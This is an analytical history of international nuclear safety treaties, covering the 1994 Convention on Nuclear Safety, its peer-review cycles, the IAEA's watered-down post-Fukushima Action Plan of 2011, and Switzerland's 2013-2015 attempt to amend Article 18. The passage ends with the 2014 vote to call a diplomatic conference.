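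In September 1991, 350 experts from more than 40 countries attended an IAEA conference on the safety of nuclear power. They recommended that the agency outline a treaty through which governments could legally commit to certain safety standards. The same month, the heads of the nuclear regulators of seven industrialised countries agreed to work towards a binding framework. Blix planned to put the outline before the Board of Governors in February 1992. The agency's director of nuclear safety thought that such a treaty would need some form of verification, because governments could interpret the same standard differently, and that the IAEA could use its review missions for this.

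## The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety relies on general principles and national reports, without the compulsory standards and inspections that some governments had proposed in 1986. Governments with reactors generally wanted this approach, and they settled the main points early.

### The first choices

Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed the treaty at the IAEA's safety conference in September 1991, according to negotiating papers attached to *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)* (Stoiber, 1994), a memorandum by the NRC's head of international programmes. In December a small group of experts advised the IAEA that the treaty should emphasise general principles and procedures over technical details. The Board of Governors then opened the drafting to all member states, and experts from 45 countries held the first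 of seven meetings in May 1992.

Jankowitsch and Flakus, two IAEA staff members, record what the experts agreed that year in *International convention on nuclear safety*. In May the experts decided to take most of the obligations from the agency's draft Safety Fundamentals, the most general of its safety publications. They also decided that the parties would report on how they carried out these obligations and meet to review the reports. In October they agreed that the treaty should have an "incentive character".

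An incentive convention is a treaty designed to encourage weak performers to join and improve, instead of punishing breaches. The weak performers here were mainly countries with older Soviet-designed reactors. In interviews for GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993), American officials said these countries probably would not sign a treaty with strict rules they could not meet.

### What 24 governments wanted

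GAO interviewed representatives of 24 IAEA member states during the drafting. Twenty-one wanted a treaty of general principles and opposed enforcement by any international body. All but one had reactors operating or under construction. The other three wanted binding technical standards and an international regulatory body to oversee the treaty, and two also wanted compulsory inspections. None of the three had nuclear power plants, but all had neighbours that did.

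GAO did not name the three countries. It had interviewed only four without active nuclear power programmes (Austria, Ireland, Italy and Portugal), so the three must have been among those. Finland and Germany were also among the 24, and both had reactors, so they must have been in the majority. GAO did not explain why they had given up their 1986 proposal. They may have decided that a weak treaty Russia would join was better than a strict one it would not.

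The 21 to 3 split probably overstates how unpopular strict rules were among the IAEA's 114 members. GAO picked the countries itself, and 18 of the 24 had working reactors, while most of the agency's members had none. But those 18 countries ran 87 percent of the world's nuclear power plants. The interviews are therefore good evidence that a strict treaty would have had trouble attracting the countries it most needed.

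Two of the three dissenting governments rejected the American argument about the lowest common denominator. They said Western countries already did better than the proposed standards, which were meant to bring the problem reactors up to an acceptable minimum. Several governments in the majority replied, in effect, that the countries with problem reactors would then stay out of the convention.

Some governments that opposed binding standards were willing to accept a compromise, in which the parties would compare each other's reports against international standards. No country would have had to meet the standards, but everyone could have seen how far each one fell short. The United States opposed this too, partly because it believed that a good review depended on reviewers with experience of running reactors. That is a weak reason, since experienced reviewers can also use standards, as those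 on IAEA review missions already did.

The director of the IAEA's nuclear safety division told GAO that opponents of nuclear power could easily consider the draft convention weak and lacking in substance. The deputy director thought it would be technically flawed unless it dealt with the reactors that people were worried about. A few governments wanted deadlines for upgrading those reactors, but the final treaty has none.

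### The fear of being in breach on signing

The negotiators spent much of their time on what would happen to a country that could not comply. Stoiber told the NRC's commissioners that some governments feared being "automatically in violation of the convention at the moment we sign".

The fear was reasonable, because if the treaty had required every reactor to have a containment structure, any country running a reactor without one would have been in breach on the day it joined. The negotiators left out the penalties and the technical requirements rather than exempting such reactors for a fixed period. The United States and Brazil worked out guidance with about 30 other missions in Vienna. Under this guidance, a country that could not show it met an obligation would use its report to describe what it was doing, or planned to do, about it.

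Stoiber also wrote that no state had been willing to accept a multilateral regulator. This is hard to reconcile with GAO's interviews, according to which three governments had wanted an international regulatory body. Those governments may have dropped the idea once they saw they would lose. Stoiber also had some reason to make the alternatives look hopeless, because he was defending the draft to his own commissioners, who might soon have to defend it to Congress.

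In March 1994 US Senator Bob Graham introduced a resolution calling for effective safety standards for existing and new plants, and for an international ban on exporting nuclear power technology to any country that had not agreed to abide by the treaty. Stoiber answered that the treaty was meant to help countries improve, not necessarily to punish them for falling short. But the ban would have applied to countries that stayed out of the treaty, whether or not their reactors were safe. It would have given countries a strong reason to join, which an incentive convention needed.

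### The disputes of 1994

By February 1994 the experts had an almost complete draft. A diplomatic conference with the power to adopt it as a treaty opened in Vienna on 14 June. American officials mainly wanted to stop other governments from reopening the text. The draft instructions for their delegation, attached to Stoiber's memorandum, show what worried them.

The IAEA's role was one concern. In 1993 the heads of its nuclear safety division had suggested that the agency could analyse countries' reports and verify their progress. By 1994 American officials had heard that the agency might ask for a smaller role, checking all the reports for completeness and consistency. They told their delegation to object even to this and to get the question postponed until the treaty was in force. Under the final text, the IAEA organises the meetings and passes on documents, and it can do more only if the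 parties agree by consensus.

The officials also worried about voting at the conference, which every state could attend and where a two-thirds majority could change the text if consensus failed. According to the instructions, the United States might have to reconsider taking part if states without reactors used their votes to undo the main compromises. About 30 countries had operating reactors. Eighty-four countries came to the conference, so if all 30 were there, the other 54 would have been two votes short of two-thirds. Winning a vote would have achieved little anyway, because the losing governments could have refused to ratify.

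Two other disputes affected what the treaty would cover and what it would offer:

- Finland proposed that governments voluntarily declare that they would apply the treaty's principles to all their nuclear installations, including military ones. It pointed out that the nuclear-weapon states had made a similar declaration about accident reporting in 1986. The United States and Canada both protested to the Finnish government, although the declaration would have been optional.
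- Brazil, China, Cuba, India and Pakistan wanted the treaty to promote technical cooperation. Pakistan wanted suppliers to be obliged to provide safety information and technology throughout a plant's life. The United States refused, because this would have interfered with private companies and with Congress's control of spending. It was prepared to accept a general mention of cooperation among the treaty's objectives.

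The second dispute left governments with few reasons to join the incentive convention. A government with dangerous reactors would gain advice and a better reputation, but no right to money or equipment. Western governments did pay for safety work on Soviet-designed reactors, but through separate programmes, at a cost that GAO later put at $1.9 billion.

The conference adopted the treaty without a vote on 17 June 1994. Forty-five countries signed it in the week it opened that September. To take effect, it needed 22 ratifications, including 17 from countries with at least one reactor that had started up, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996. The United States did not ratify until 1999, although Stoiber had thought it important for the country to be a party from the beginning, because the first parties would settle how the reviews worked.

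### What the articles require

The IAEA's convention covers land-based civil nuclear power plants and the fuel and waste stores on the same site that are directly related to running the plant. It leaves out research reactors, separate reprocessing plants, ships and everything military. Sixteen of the 24 governments that GAO interviewed had wanted it to cover more. The convention would not have covered an accident that happened during the negotiations, in April 1993, at a reprocessing plant in a Russian military complex. The experts accepted the narrow scope on the understanding that governments would negotiate a separate treaty on radioactive waste.

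Articles 7 and 8 require each party to set safety requirements in its own law, license and inspect its plants, and be able to suspend or revoke a licence. Each party must also give its regulator enough authority, competence and resources, and effectively separate the regulator's work from that of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. These are among the treaty's firmest obligations and among the easiest for other governments to check from a distance, since they can read the laws and the organisation chart.

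Negotiators wrote Article 6 to deal with the old Soviet-designed reactors. A party must review the safety of its existing plants as soon as possible and urgently make all "reasonably practicable improvements". If it cannot upgrade a plant, it should plan to close it as soon as practically possible. In setting the closure date, the party can consider its energy supply, the alternatives, and the social, environmental and economic effects. A government short of electricity could therefore keep a bad reactor running for a long time.

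The text that Jankowitsch and Flakus reproduce uses "shall" for the review and the improvements, but only "should" for closing a plant that cannot be upgraded. Washington writes in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, a 1997 law review article, that negotiators softened the language because some states said they could not afford to close reactors without compensation. In 1995 the State Department told the president that a party "must" implement plans to shut down a plant it could not upgrade, but in 2010 it told GAO that the treaty was never meant to have authority to require closures. The two statements are compatible only if each government is left to enforce the duty on itself.

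Article 17 requires each party to have procedures for assessing anything about a plant's site that could affect safety, such as the risk of earthquakes or floods, and for reassessing it as necessary during the plant's life. Each party must also consult neighbouring parties that a proposed plant is likely to affect and, if they ask, give them enough information to make their own assessment, but the neighbours cannot veto the plant.

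Article 18 concerns design and construction. Each party must ensure that its plants have several reliable layers of protection against a radioactive release (defence in depth), that the plants' technology has been proven by experience, testing or analysis, and that operators can manage the plants easily. The article doesn't specify which layers a plant needs or how strong they must be, which is why Switzerland tried to tighten it after Fukushima.

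Almost all of these safety duties require each party to "take the appropriate steps", and the party itself decides which steps are appropriate. If another party disagrees, the two consult at a meeting of the parties. Unlike the Early Notification Convention, the treaty does not provide for arbitration or recourse to a court.

### One review cycle

The cycle that began in 2009 shows how the reviews worked by the time of Fukushima. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010) describes the procedure, which ran as follows:

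1. The parties scheduled an organisational meeting for September 2009, 19 months before the review meeting due in April 2011. At such a meeting they elect officers and divide themselves into six country groups. The six countries with the most reactors always go into different groups.
2. Each party writes a national report on how it has carried out every obligation. This applies to countries without reactors too. The United States and Japan both published theirs in September 2010.
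3. Over the next seven months or so, the parties read each other's reports and send written questions. The country that wrote the report answers them in writing.
4. At the review meeting in Vienna, which takes place behind closed doors, each country presents its report to its group and takes more questions. In the early cycles, a party outside the group could ask questions only in writing, months ahead. By 2008 any party could ask about any report.
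5. The parties adopt a short public summary by consensus. They must also set a date for the next review meeting, no more than three years later.

Since the cycle includes no plant visits, the reviewers depend on the country's own account and whatever they already know.

The NRC's summary of the treaty for the American report lists four obligations: to submit a report, review other parties' reports, answer questions, and take part in the meetings. The table separates these and other compulsory steps from the voluntary ones.

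| Action | Does the treaty require it? |
|---|---|
| Report on every obligation at least every three years | Yes |
| Send a delegate to the meetings | Yes |
| Answer other parties' questions | Yes, according to the NRC; the text only guarantees others a reasonable opportunity to seek clarification |
| Improve existing plants where reasonably practicable | Yes, but the party judges what is practicable |
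| Publish the national report | No |
| Admit a review mission | No |
| Meet the IAEA's safety standards | No |
| Follow the reviewers' advice | No |

A government worried about a reactor in a neighboring country can request an extraordinary meeting between reviews, but a majority of the parties must support the request. This is the treaty's closest equivalent to the inspections on demand that Ireland had proposed.

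### Whether peer pressure could work

Washington wrote before the first review meeting, so she was predicting how peer review would work. She argued that it works by giving people more to lose if they fall short. A scientist who shows colleagues bad data can lose their respect, and with it promotions and grants. She expected officials to want the approval of other countries' experts in the same way, and to accept criticism more readily from people who knew how hard it was to run or regulate a reactor.

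The comparison with science is flawed because a scientist's peers often help decide who gets grants and promotions, while the parties to the treaty have nothing to withhold from a country that ignores them. Its officials may be embarrassed for a few days in Vienna, but that is a weak incentive to replace a reactor, which costs billions.

Washington also saw a danger that reviewers would be too lenient. They might sympathise with a fellow regulator's difficulties, or hope for gentle treatment when their own turn came. They might also tone down their public statements to avoid alarming people about nuclear power. She suggested small groups that stayed together for a long time, visits to some countries before the review meetings, and public conclusions that named the countries concerned.

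The parties did not adopt the visits or the naming. The groups did stay much the same from one meeting to the next, at least among countries with reactors, but by 2010 NRC officials thought this was a drawback and wanted more variety so that a wider range of countries could learn from each other. This would have meant giving up some of the familiarity that the US government thought peer pressure depended on.

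### What GAO found in 2010

GAO surveyed the 64 parties for which the treaty was then in force, and 32 completed the survey. Nearly all said the treaty had helped strengthen safety at home and worldwide. Three-quarters thought the national reports had improved over the previous ten years.

These answers deserve some caution because GAO was asking governments to judge a process in which they were both the reviewers and the reviewed. The low response rate may not have distorted the results much, since the countries that replied resembled those that did not in region, number of reactors and other respects. The specific examples are more persuasive. Representatives of China and Pakistan told GAO that the treaty had influenced their countries to make their regulators more independent. After questions about its 2008 report, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with state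 governments and licence holders, but this did not commit it to adopting them.

GAO's 2010 report also identified practical problems. Half of the parties that replied said a lack of resources had limited their ability to attend review meetings. More than three-quarters could not send people to all the country groups, which met at the same time. Some countries did not have the staff to read other countries' reports and write questions about them, which weakened peer pressure.

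The treaty also had no agreed measures of progress, and half of respondents said this made it less useful. GAO recommended that the State Department, working with the NRC, encourage countries to include such measures in their reports. The NRC described its planned response in a letter to the Senate that July (NRC, 2010). The World Association of Nuclear Operators was already publishing figures on matters such as unplanned reactor shutdowns, so the lack of measures was not a technical problem.

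Few outsiders could follow the reviews. Thirty parties posted their national reports on the IAEA's public website for the 2005 meeting, but only 26 or 28 did so for 2008 (GAO gives both figures), even though the convention had more parties by then. Five posted their answers to questions. Most of the parties that replied to GAO wanted the public to know more about the results, yet about two-thirds opposed letting the public watch the meetings. Some said that confidentiality had made their reports more comprehensive. That may well be true, but confidentiality also let a government ignore its reviewers without its voters finding out.

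### The Soviet-designed reactors

According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1999), testimony to Congress, the United States regarded the treaty as one of its main policy tools for influencing countries with Soviet-designed reactors. By 2010 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined, including Russia and Ukraine. Iran, which was about to start its first plant, had not.

The convention had much less visible effect on the reactors themselves. More than 13 years after it took effect, Russia was still running 11 reactors of the Chernobyl type. Russian regulators told GAO that they had made adequate safety upgrades and would keep the reactors running for the foreseeable future, but Western experts still considered them the most dangerous kind. Both positions could be consistent with Article 6, because Russia decided for itself which improvements were practicable.

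Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia closed their eight most worrying reactors because the European Union made closure a condition of membership. This is good evidence that outside pressure could get reactors closed when the reward was large enough. It also weakens the argument that strict demands would only have driven such countries away, although the EU had far more to offer than any nuclear safety treaty. Russia was not trying to join the EU, and nobody offered it anything comparable.

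### Japan's report of September 2010

The Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010) described how the country was implementing its obligations under the treaty. The other parties had had the report for about six months when the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, and were due to discuss it in Vienna in April.

Two of those obligations were directly relevant to the Fukushima accident. Article 17 required Japan to reassess the hazards of its sites as necessary, and the tsunami was far higher than Fukushima Daiichi had been designed to withstand. Article 8 required effective separation between regulating nuclear energy and promoting it. Japan's main reactor regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power.

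Other governments could have learned about the second problem without visiting a plant. Japan's regulator had been inside the ministry since 2001, and the parties had held review meetings in 2002, 2005 and 2008. Their public summary of the 2008 meeting mentioned continuing concern about the independence of some countries' regulators. But the parties discussed individual countries in confidence, and Japan had not posted its 2008 report on the IAEA's website. A Japanese reader therefore could not have told from the summary whether Japan was one of those countries.

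Compulsory review missions might not have worked better. According to GAO, Japan had voluntarily hosted two IAEA reviews of its regulator by the end of 2009, but the regulator was still part of the ministry when the tsunami struck.

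## The 2011 proposal for compulsory IAEA reviews after Fukushima

In June 2011 the head of the IAEA proposed that its experts review about one in ten of the world's reactors over three years, choosing them at random. By September the agency's members had reduced this to a request that each country with nuclear power voluntarily host one review mission. They made most of the changes in August. Journalists obtained three of the drafts, which show when much of the wording changed.

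### Russia's call for binding rules

The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety held their scheduled review meeting in April 2011, a few weeks after the accident. They agreed to meet again in August 2012 to share what they had learned, according to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* by Burns (2012), who was the NRC's general counsel until that year.

According to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin to Push Nuke Rules at G8* (2011), President Dmitry Medvedev planned to use the G8 summit in late May to call for compulsory IAEA safety standards. Russia also wanted to restrict the building of reactors in earthquake-prone areas and to make governments, rather than companies, lead the response to a serious accident.

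Russia proposed to put its rules into the existing treaties. By June, one country, probably Russia, had already sent the IAEA an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The conference papers that mention the amendment do not name the country.

Russia had a commercial interest in restoring confidence in nuclear power. Its state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, was building 14 of the 62 reactors under construction worldwide and looking for more orders. Greenpeace's energy chief in Russia called the initiative public relations, which may be unfair, since a government can want both to sell reactors and to make them safe. But the two specific rules concerned where to build new reactors and who should run the emergency response, and neither would have required changes to Russia's Chernobyl-type reactors. Compulsory standards might have required changes, depending on how negotiators wrote them.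 Russia later opposed Switzerland's amendment to the same treaty, so its position in 2011 is weak evidence that it would have accepted strict rules for its old plants.

### What Amano proposed

On 30 March, less than three weeks after the tsunami, Yukiya Amano, the Japanese diplomat who headed the IAEA, called for a ministerial conference. It met in Vienna from 20 to 24 June. According to the conference report by the IAEA (2011), Amano made five main proposals: stronger safety standards that every country would apply, regular reviews of all nuclear power plants, more independent regulators, better preparation for emergencies, and a larger role for the agency in analysing accidents as they unfolded.

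The second proposal was the most controversial. Each country would first assess its own plants against earthquakes, tsunamis and floods within 12 to 18 months. The IAEA would then conduct its own reviews, visiting perhaps one plant in ten, chosen at random, over three years. It would send the reports to all its member states and return to check whether the plants had followed its advice. Amano suggested that power companies could help to pay, according to *UN atom chief urges nuclear safety inspections tests* (Shields, 2011).

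Amano did not quite propose mandatory reviews, though news reports often described them that way. Governments would have consented in advance, which is why he thought the system could start without changing the treaties. A government could have refused consent without breaking any rule, but by agreeing it would have given up much of a host's usual control over a mission before knowing which of its plants the IAEA would pick.

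A random draw would have stopped governments from offering only their best reactors, but it would not have sent reviewers to the most worrying ones first. It would also have been slow, since at one in ten reactors every three years, an average reactor would wait 30 years for a review. The promise of a return visit may have been more useful. The IAEA had reviewed Japan's regulator in 2007, and in June 2011 Amano was still asking for a follow-up in 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Cooperation for the post-Fukushima era*. The regulator had not become independent in the meantime.

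### What the conference agreed

Some participants went further than Amano. In a working session chaired by Mike Weightman, Britain's chief nuclear inspector, one participant suggested making the IAEA's reviews of plants, regulators and emergency plans mandatory for every country running or building a nuclear power plant, and publishing the results. The IAEA's *Chairpersons' Summaries* (2011) records this suggestion and the idea of starting with older plants. Another session, chaired by former NRC chairman Richard Meserve, discussed having countries consent to reviews in advance, reviewing each country's regulator every ten years, and publishing a list of countries that had not yet had a review.

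The summaries introduce most of these ideas with phrases such as "it was suggested", so they do not show which governments, or how many, supported them. The American Nuclear Society reported at the time that some countries resisted mandatory reviews. The IAEA was also more cautious by September. The June summary recorded a suggestion that mission results be published, but the September report on the same conference added "with the consent of the State concerned". The September report still mentioned the proposal for mandatory reviews with public results.

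The ministers had promised much less. Their governments had settled the text of a declaration in five rounds of talks before the conference, and they adopted it unanimously on the first day, four days before the chairs of the working sessions presented their summaries. In it, they stressed the benefits of expert reviews, undertook to "consider the possibility" of strengthening international law, and asked Amano to draft an action plan by September. The Hindu's *Nuclear safety must be improved, says IAEA chief* (2011) reported that most countries at the conference preferred voluntary rules, while the IAEA's report says that Amano's five proposals had broad support. Both may be true, because a government could welcome more reviews without agreeing to let the IAEA choose one of its own plants for review.

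### Three drafts in August

The IAEA circulated a first draft of the Action Plan on Nuclear Safety on 11 August. Dahl described that draft for Reuters in *U.N. atom body wants wider nuclear safety checks*. After a first round of consultations on 18 August, Reuters (2011) obtained a second draft around the 23rd. A second round followed on the 25th, and Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) covered the third draft, dated 29 August. The UK government's *UK's report on progress with the implementation of the relevant actions* (2013) gives the final wording as it goes through the plan clause by clause.

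| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Adopted plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of plants | IAEA reviews one reactor in ten over three years | Each country with plants hosts at least one mission in three years | Same, with "voluntarily" added | Same as third draft |
| Peer reviews in general | Not reported | Countries "commit to periodically invite" them | Countries "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" them | Same as third draft |
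| Reviews of regulators | Every ten years | Every ten years | Not reported | Voluntary, "on a regular basis", with a follow-up within three years |
| IAEA reviews of countries' own safety assessments | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Only on request |

Random selection was dropped first. Dahl noted that the first draft gave no details of how the IAEA would choose the reactors, and a nuclear expert told Reuters that member states had weakened Amano's June proposals.

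The second draft dropped the target of one reactor in ten and kept the rule that a mission needs an invitation, but all 29 or so countries with nuclear power were now expected to issue one. That made a review more likely for a country with a single reactor, which would have had only a one in ten chance of being reviewed in three years under a random draw. But the change helped countries with many reactors. The United States had 104, so a draw would have picked about ten of them on average, whereas one mission to a plant of its choice would have been enough under the second draft.

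The third draft removed what obligation there was by encouraging governments to host reviews voluntarily instead of committing them to invite reviews. That commitment would have been political, and other governments could have complained if a country broke it. The three-year period stayed in the text, but a country could let it pass without hosting a mission and still say it had followed the plan. The IAEA also deleted the second draft's statement that robust implementation would be "a significant step forward in strengthening nuclear safety".

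The first two drafts included a ten-year interval between reviews of regulators, but the final text did not. The plan gained a three-year limit for follow-up missions, which is useful only if a regulator has had a first mission.

### Who objected, and why

Diplomats told Reuters that the United States, India, Pakistan and China were among the countries stressing the primary role of national authorities. After the Board of Governors approved the plan, AFP's *Post-Fukushima UN 'action plan' approved* (2011) reported that diplomats mainly blamed American pressure but also named China. These accounts call for some caution because the Board met behind closed doors and most of the information comes from unnamed diplomats, some from countries that had wanted a stricter plan. However, the United States had taken the same position in every earlier round of the argument.

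The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, argued publicly that countries should first finish their national assessments and act on the results, using existing instruments and programmes. This was a fair point in September 2011, when regulators everywhere were busy checking their own plants and the experts needed for review missions were doing that work. But it is an argument about what to do first, and does not explain why a promise to host one mission by 2014 had to be voluntary.

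The news reports do not explain the positions of India, Pakistan or China in detail. The Moscow Times mentioned rivalries between nuclear countries, including India and Pakistan, as an obstacle to binding rules. Presumably neither of the two would want the other's experts or allies inspecting its reactors. A senior diplomat from a developing country told the newspaper that "nobody would like to be subject to verification of compliance", and that even supporters of compulsory rules recognised the difficulties.

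Time also helped the objectors. At the end of August, less than six months after the accident, one Western diplomat said that people were less willing to act together as thoughts of Fukushima faded.

In 1986, France and Canada both wanted safety left to each country, but by 2011 they had changed sides. *Atomic Agency Agrees to 'Watered-down' Nuclear Safety Tests* (Lynch, 2011) reports that France wanted stricter international action, and that Canada's representative told the Board that people would see the plan as "a timid response", with few new commitments and little extra transparency or peer review. Germany, which had decided to close all its reactors by 2022, was also disappointed.

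Switzerland called the plan "a considerable step backwards" from what a large share of member states had wanted in June. The plan was well short of Amano's speech and the working sessions, but only a small step back from the ministers' declaration, which had never promised compulsory reviews.

### The plan that governments adopted

The Board approved the plan by consensus on 13 September, and the General Conference endorsed it unanimously on 22 September. The critics could have withheld their consent, but then there would probably have been no plan.

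The first draft had covered ten areas, and the final plan covered twelve. The IAEA lists them as:

- safety assessments of nuclear power plants
- IAEA peer reviews
- emergency preparedness and response
- national regulatory bodies
- operating organisations
- IAEA safety standards
- the international legal framework
- countries planning a nuclear power programme
- training and other capacity building
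- protection of people and the environment from radiation
- communication
- research and development.

Under the legal heading, countries were to look for ways to make the existing treaties work better and to "consider proposals made to amend" both the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the Early Notification Convention. This kept Russia's idea of amending the treaties under consideration without committing any country to it. On standards, countries were to use the IAEA's "as broadly and effectively as possible", so they could still choose which ones to apply.

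Mark Hibbs, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought many of the measures were well reasoned and would make plants safer if countries carried them out in full. He doubted that countries would do this, because they had not committed to it.

### How many reviews took place

Hibbs was partly right about the reviews. In a speech in May 2013, more than halfway through the three-year period, Amano said that requests for missions to plants "do not appear to have increased" since Fukushima, and that several countries had still never asked for one (Dalton, 2013, *IAEA Head Calls On Nuclear Plants To Ask For Osart Missions*). He also said that demand for the agency's reviews as a whole was growing, and that countries new to nuclear power were especially interested in reviews of their preparations for a first plant.

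By August 2013, Britain had hosted reviews of its regulator in 2006 and 2009 and was about to receive a follow-up. But its government was still "considering the business case" for a mission to a plant, weighing the cost against the reviews that its operators already received from industry bodies. The word "voluntarily" made a practical difference, since even a country so used to foreign reviewers was still undecided after two years.

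The final progress report, by the IAEA (2015), lists the missions of the plan's last reporting year:

| Type of mission | New missions | Follow-up visits |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants (OSART) | 6 | 2 |
| National regulators (IRRS) | 9 | 7 |

The six plants were in France, Hungary, the Netherlands, Russia, the United States and Japan. The table leaves out two visits to the head offices of power companies. Four of the nine reviews of regulators were in countries without nuclear power plants: Cameroon, Croatia, Malta and Zimbabwe.

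Six plant missions a year would make 18 in three years. If they covered about 1.8 reactors each, as missions up to 1991 had, they would reach roughly 32 of the world's 440 reactors, or 7 percent, not very far below the 10 percent Amano had wanted. The bigger difference was that governments still chose the plants. It is also hard to tell how many of these missions resulted from the plan, since governments had been inviting them long before 2011.

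The IAEA concluded that interest in its reviews had "significantly increased" since 2011. But it acknowledged that a number of countries had yet to respond to the call to host them, and that others had not requested reviews of their older plants, which countries were supposed to start with under the plan.

### Whether voluntary measures worked faster

Defenders of the plan could point to how quickly plants changed. Burns called the decision to work within the existing treaties modest but pragmatic. He argued that the accident had not exposed a gap in the principles of nuclear safety, and that countries needed to be more vigilant in applying the principles they had already accepted. His argument fits Japan, which had already accepted the relevant duties by treaty.

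The industry acted first. By the June conference, the World Association of Nuclear Operators had asked every nuclear plant in the world to check that it could cope with a total loss of power, a fire or a flood, and all except the two Fukushima plants had replied. About a third of reactors needed revised procedures, and more than a tenth needed better availability of equipment. The director general of the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, warned governments against symbolic gestures and said changes should bring a real gain in safety at a reasonable cost.

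A task force of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made recommendations in July 2011, and in March 2012 the commission ordered American plants to improve their defences. By 2015 every party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that had nuclear power plants had reported on how its plants would withstand extreme natural events. Most had made these assessments through an international process that included peer review, such as the European Union's stress tests. Operators had bought mobile generators and pumps, and had improved the ways of cooling a damaged reactor and relieving the pressure inside it. A new treaty could not have done this in that time, since the Convention on Nuclear Safety itself took five years to get from the first proposal to entry into force.

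When the IAEA reported "considerable progress" in 2013, a Greenpeace expert replied that "not much" had been achieved and that an agency which had to promote nuclear energy could not be impartial (Dahl, 2013, *Despite Fukushima, IAEA Sees Global Progress on Nuclear Safety*). Greenpeace opposes nuclear power, but the point about impartiality is reasonable. The IAEA was assessing its own plan, so the generators and pumps are better evidence of progress than the agency's description of it.

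Some evidence also suggests that more reviews would not have helped much. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, told The Moscow Times that the IAEA and others had reviewed the Fukushima site several times, yet its emergency plan had turned out to be completely inadequate. On the other hand, the IAEA's study of follow-up visits found over 95 percent of issues resolved or progressing satisfactorily, according to World Nuclear News, though that figure covers only the problems that reviewers had noticed.

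Speed is a good argument against waiting for a treaty, and even participants in the working sessions that discussed an amendment said the response to Fukushima should not wait for it. But it does not justify the changes made to the drafts in August. Amano had designed his reviews to avoid the delay of a treaty, and governments could have consented to them in advance that September. Much of the fast work was also compulsory for the companies that did it. The NRC's orders bound American operators, for example, while a government could decline a review mission. Governments were willing to compel their own operators within a year of the accident, but not to let the IAEA choose which reactor to visit. From 2012, the governments that still wanted binding rules concentrated on amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

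## The Swiss amendment, 2013 to 2015

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding two sentences to Article 18 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers the design and construction of nuclear power plants. The first sentence set the goal that, even in an accident, plants would not release radioactive material that would contaminate the surroundings for years. Governments argued mainly about the second sentence, which applied this goal to plants already in operation. In February 2015 Switzerland gave up the amendment, and the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

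### From compulsory reviews to a design goal

Switzerland had at first wanted more than this. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) reports that, soon after Fukushima, Switzerland and Russia both proposed making IAEA peer reviews and safety standards compulsory.

In August 2012 the parties to the convention held an extraordinary meeting about the accident. They said that because a nuclear accident can displace people and contaminate land, every national regulator should look for ways to prevent severe accidents and limit their effects outside the plant. That year they also agreed to work on improving their reviews and, where appropriate, updating the treaty, according to the Council of the European Union's *Décision du Conseil adressant à la Commission des directives* (2015).

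Improving the reviews was the easier task. By April 2014 the parties had agreed by consensus on changes to the three guidance documents for the review process. The changes gave countries clearer advice on their national reports and were meant to make the reviews more open to the public. New guidance can take effect at once because no parliament has to approve it. But guidance only affects what countries report and discuss, and cannot oblige a government to change a reactor.

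Switzerland wanted to change the treaty itself. It consulted engineers, regulators and diplomats from more than 50 countries before making its proposal, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response*. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) on the later conference gives the wording. Under the amendment's first sentence, plants "shall be designed and constructed with the objectives of preventing accidents" and, if one happened, of "mitigating its effects and avoiding releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". Radionuclides are radioactive substances, such as the caesium-137 that escaped from Fukushima. Under the second sentence, "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" to find and carry out "appropriate safety improvements".

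WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators, said the aim was for the world to stop tolerating accidents that make whole areas uninhabitable for long periods. Hans Wanner, who ran the Swiss regulator, also chaired WENRA.

Switzerland was now asking for a very general technical standard. The amendment would not have made outside review compulsory. An IAEA team would still have needed an invitation to visit a plant, and the other parties would still have judged the plant from its own government's report.

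The first sentence caused little trouble in principle, since designers can plan for a goal before construction begins. The second overlapped with Article 6 of the convention, which already required each party to make all reasonably practicable improvements to its existing plants, but the amendment added a target. A government can comply with Article 6 by doing what is practicable, however much radioactivity its plant might still release in a meltdown. Under the amendment, it would also have had to compare the plant with the goal, and other parties could have asked about any shortfall. But the second sentence called only for "appropriate" improvements and did not require plants that fell short to shut down.

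### How many votes the amendment needed

Article 32, in the text the IAEA circulated, sets out how the parties can amend the convention. They first try to reach consensus on a proposal at a review meeting or an extraordinary meeting. If they fail, they can vote to send it to a diplomatic conference, which can adopt it by a vote if it can't reach consensus either. Each party then decides whether to ratify the amendment. The table gives the numbers for the 77 parties the convention had at the time.

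| Step | Majority required | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Call a diplomatic conference | Two-thirds of the parties present and voting, with at least half of all parties present | 26 if only 39 are present; more with a higher attendance |
| Adopt the amendment without consensus | Two-thirds of all parties | 52 |
| Bring the amendment into force | Ratification by three-quarters of all parties | 58 |

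Two-thirds of 77 is 51.3 and three-quarters is 57.75, so the amendment needed 52 votes and 58 ratifications. Euratom was one of the 77 parties but has no vote in addition to its member countries' votes. If the total excluded Euratom, 51 votes would have been enough to adopt the amendment, but the article refers to all parties. The convention had 98 parties by April 2026, according to the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), so the same amendment would now need 66 votes and 74 ratifications.

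Switzerland won the first vote. The parties debated its proposal at their regular review meeting from 24 March to 4 April 2014 but did not reach consensus. They then voted by the necessary two-thirds majority to hold a diplomatic conference within a year. American officials complained that the Europeans had ambushed them by calling the vote.

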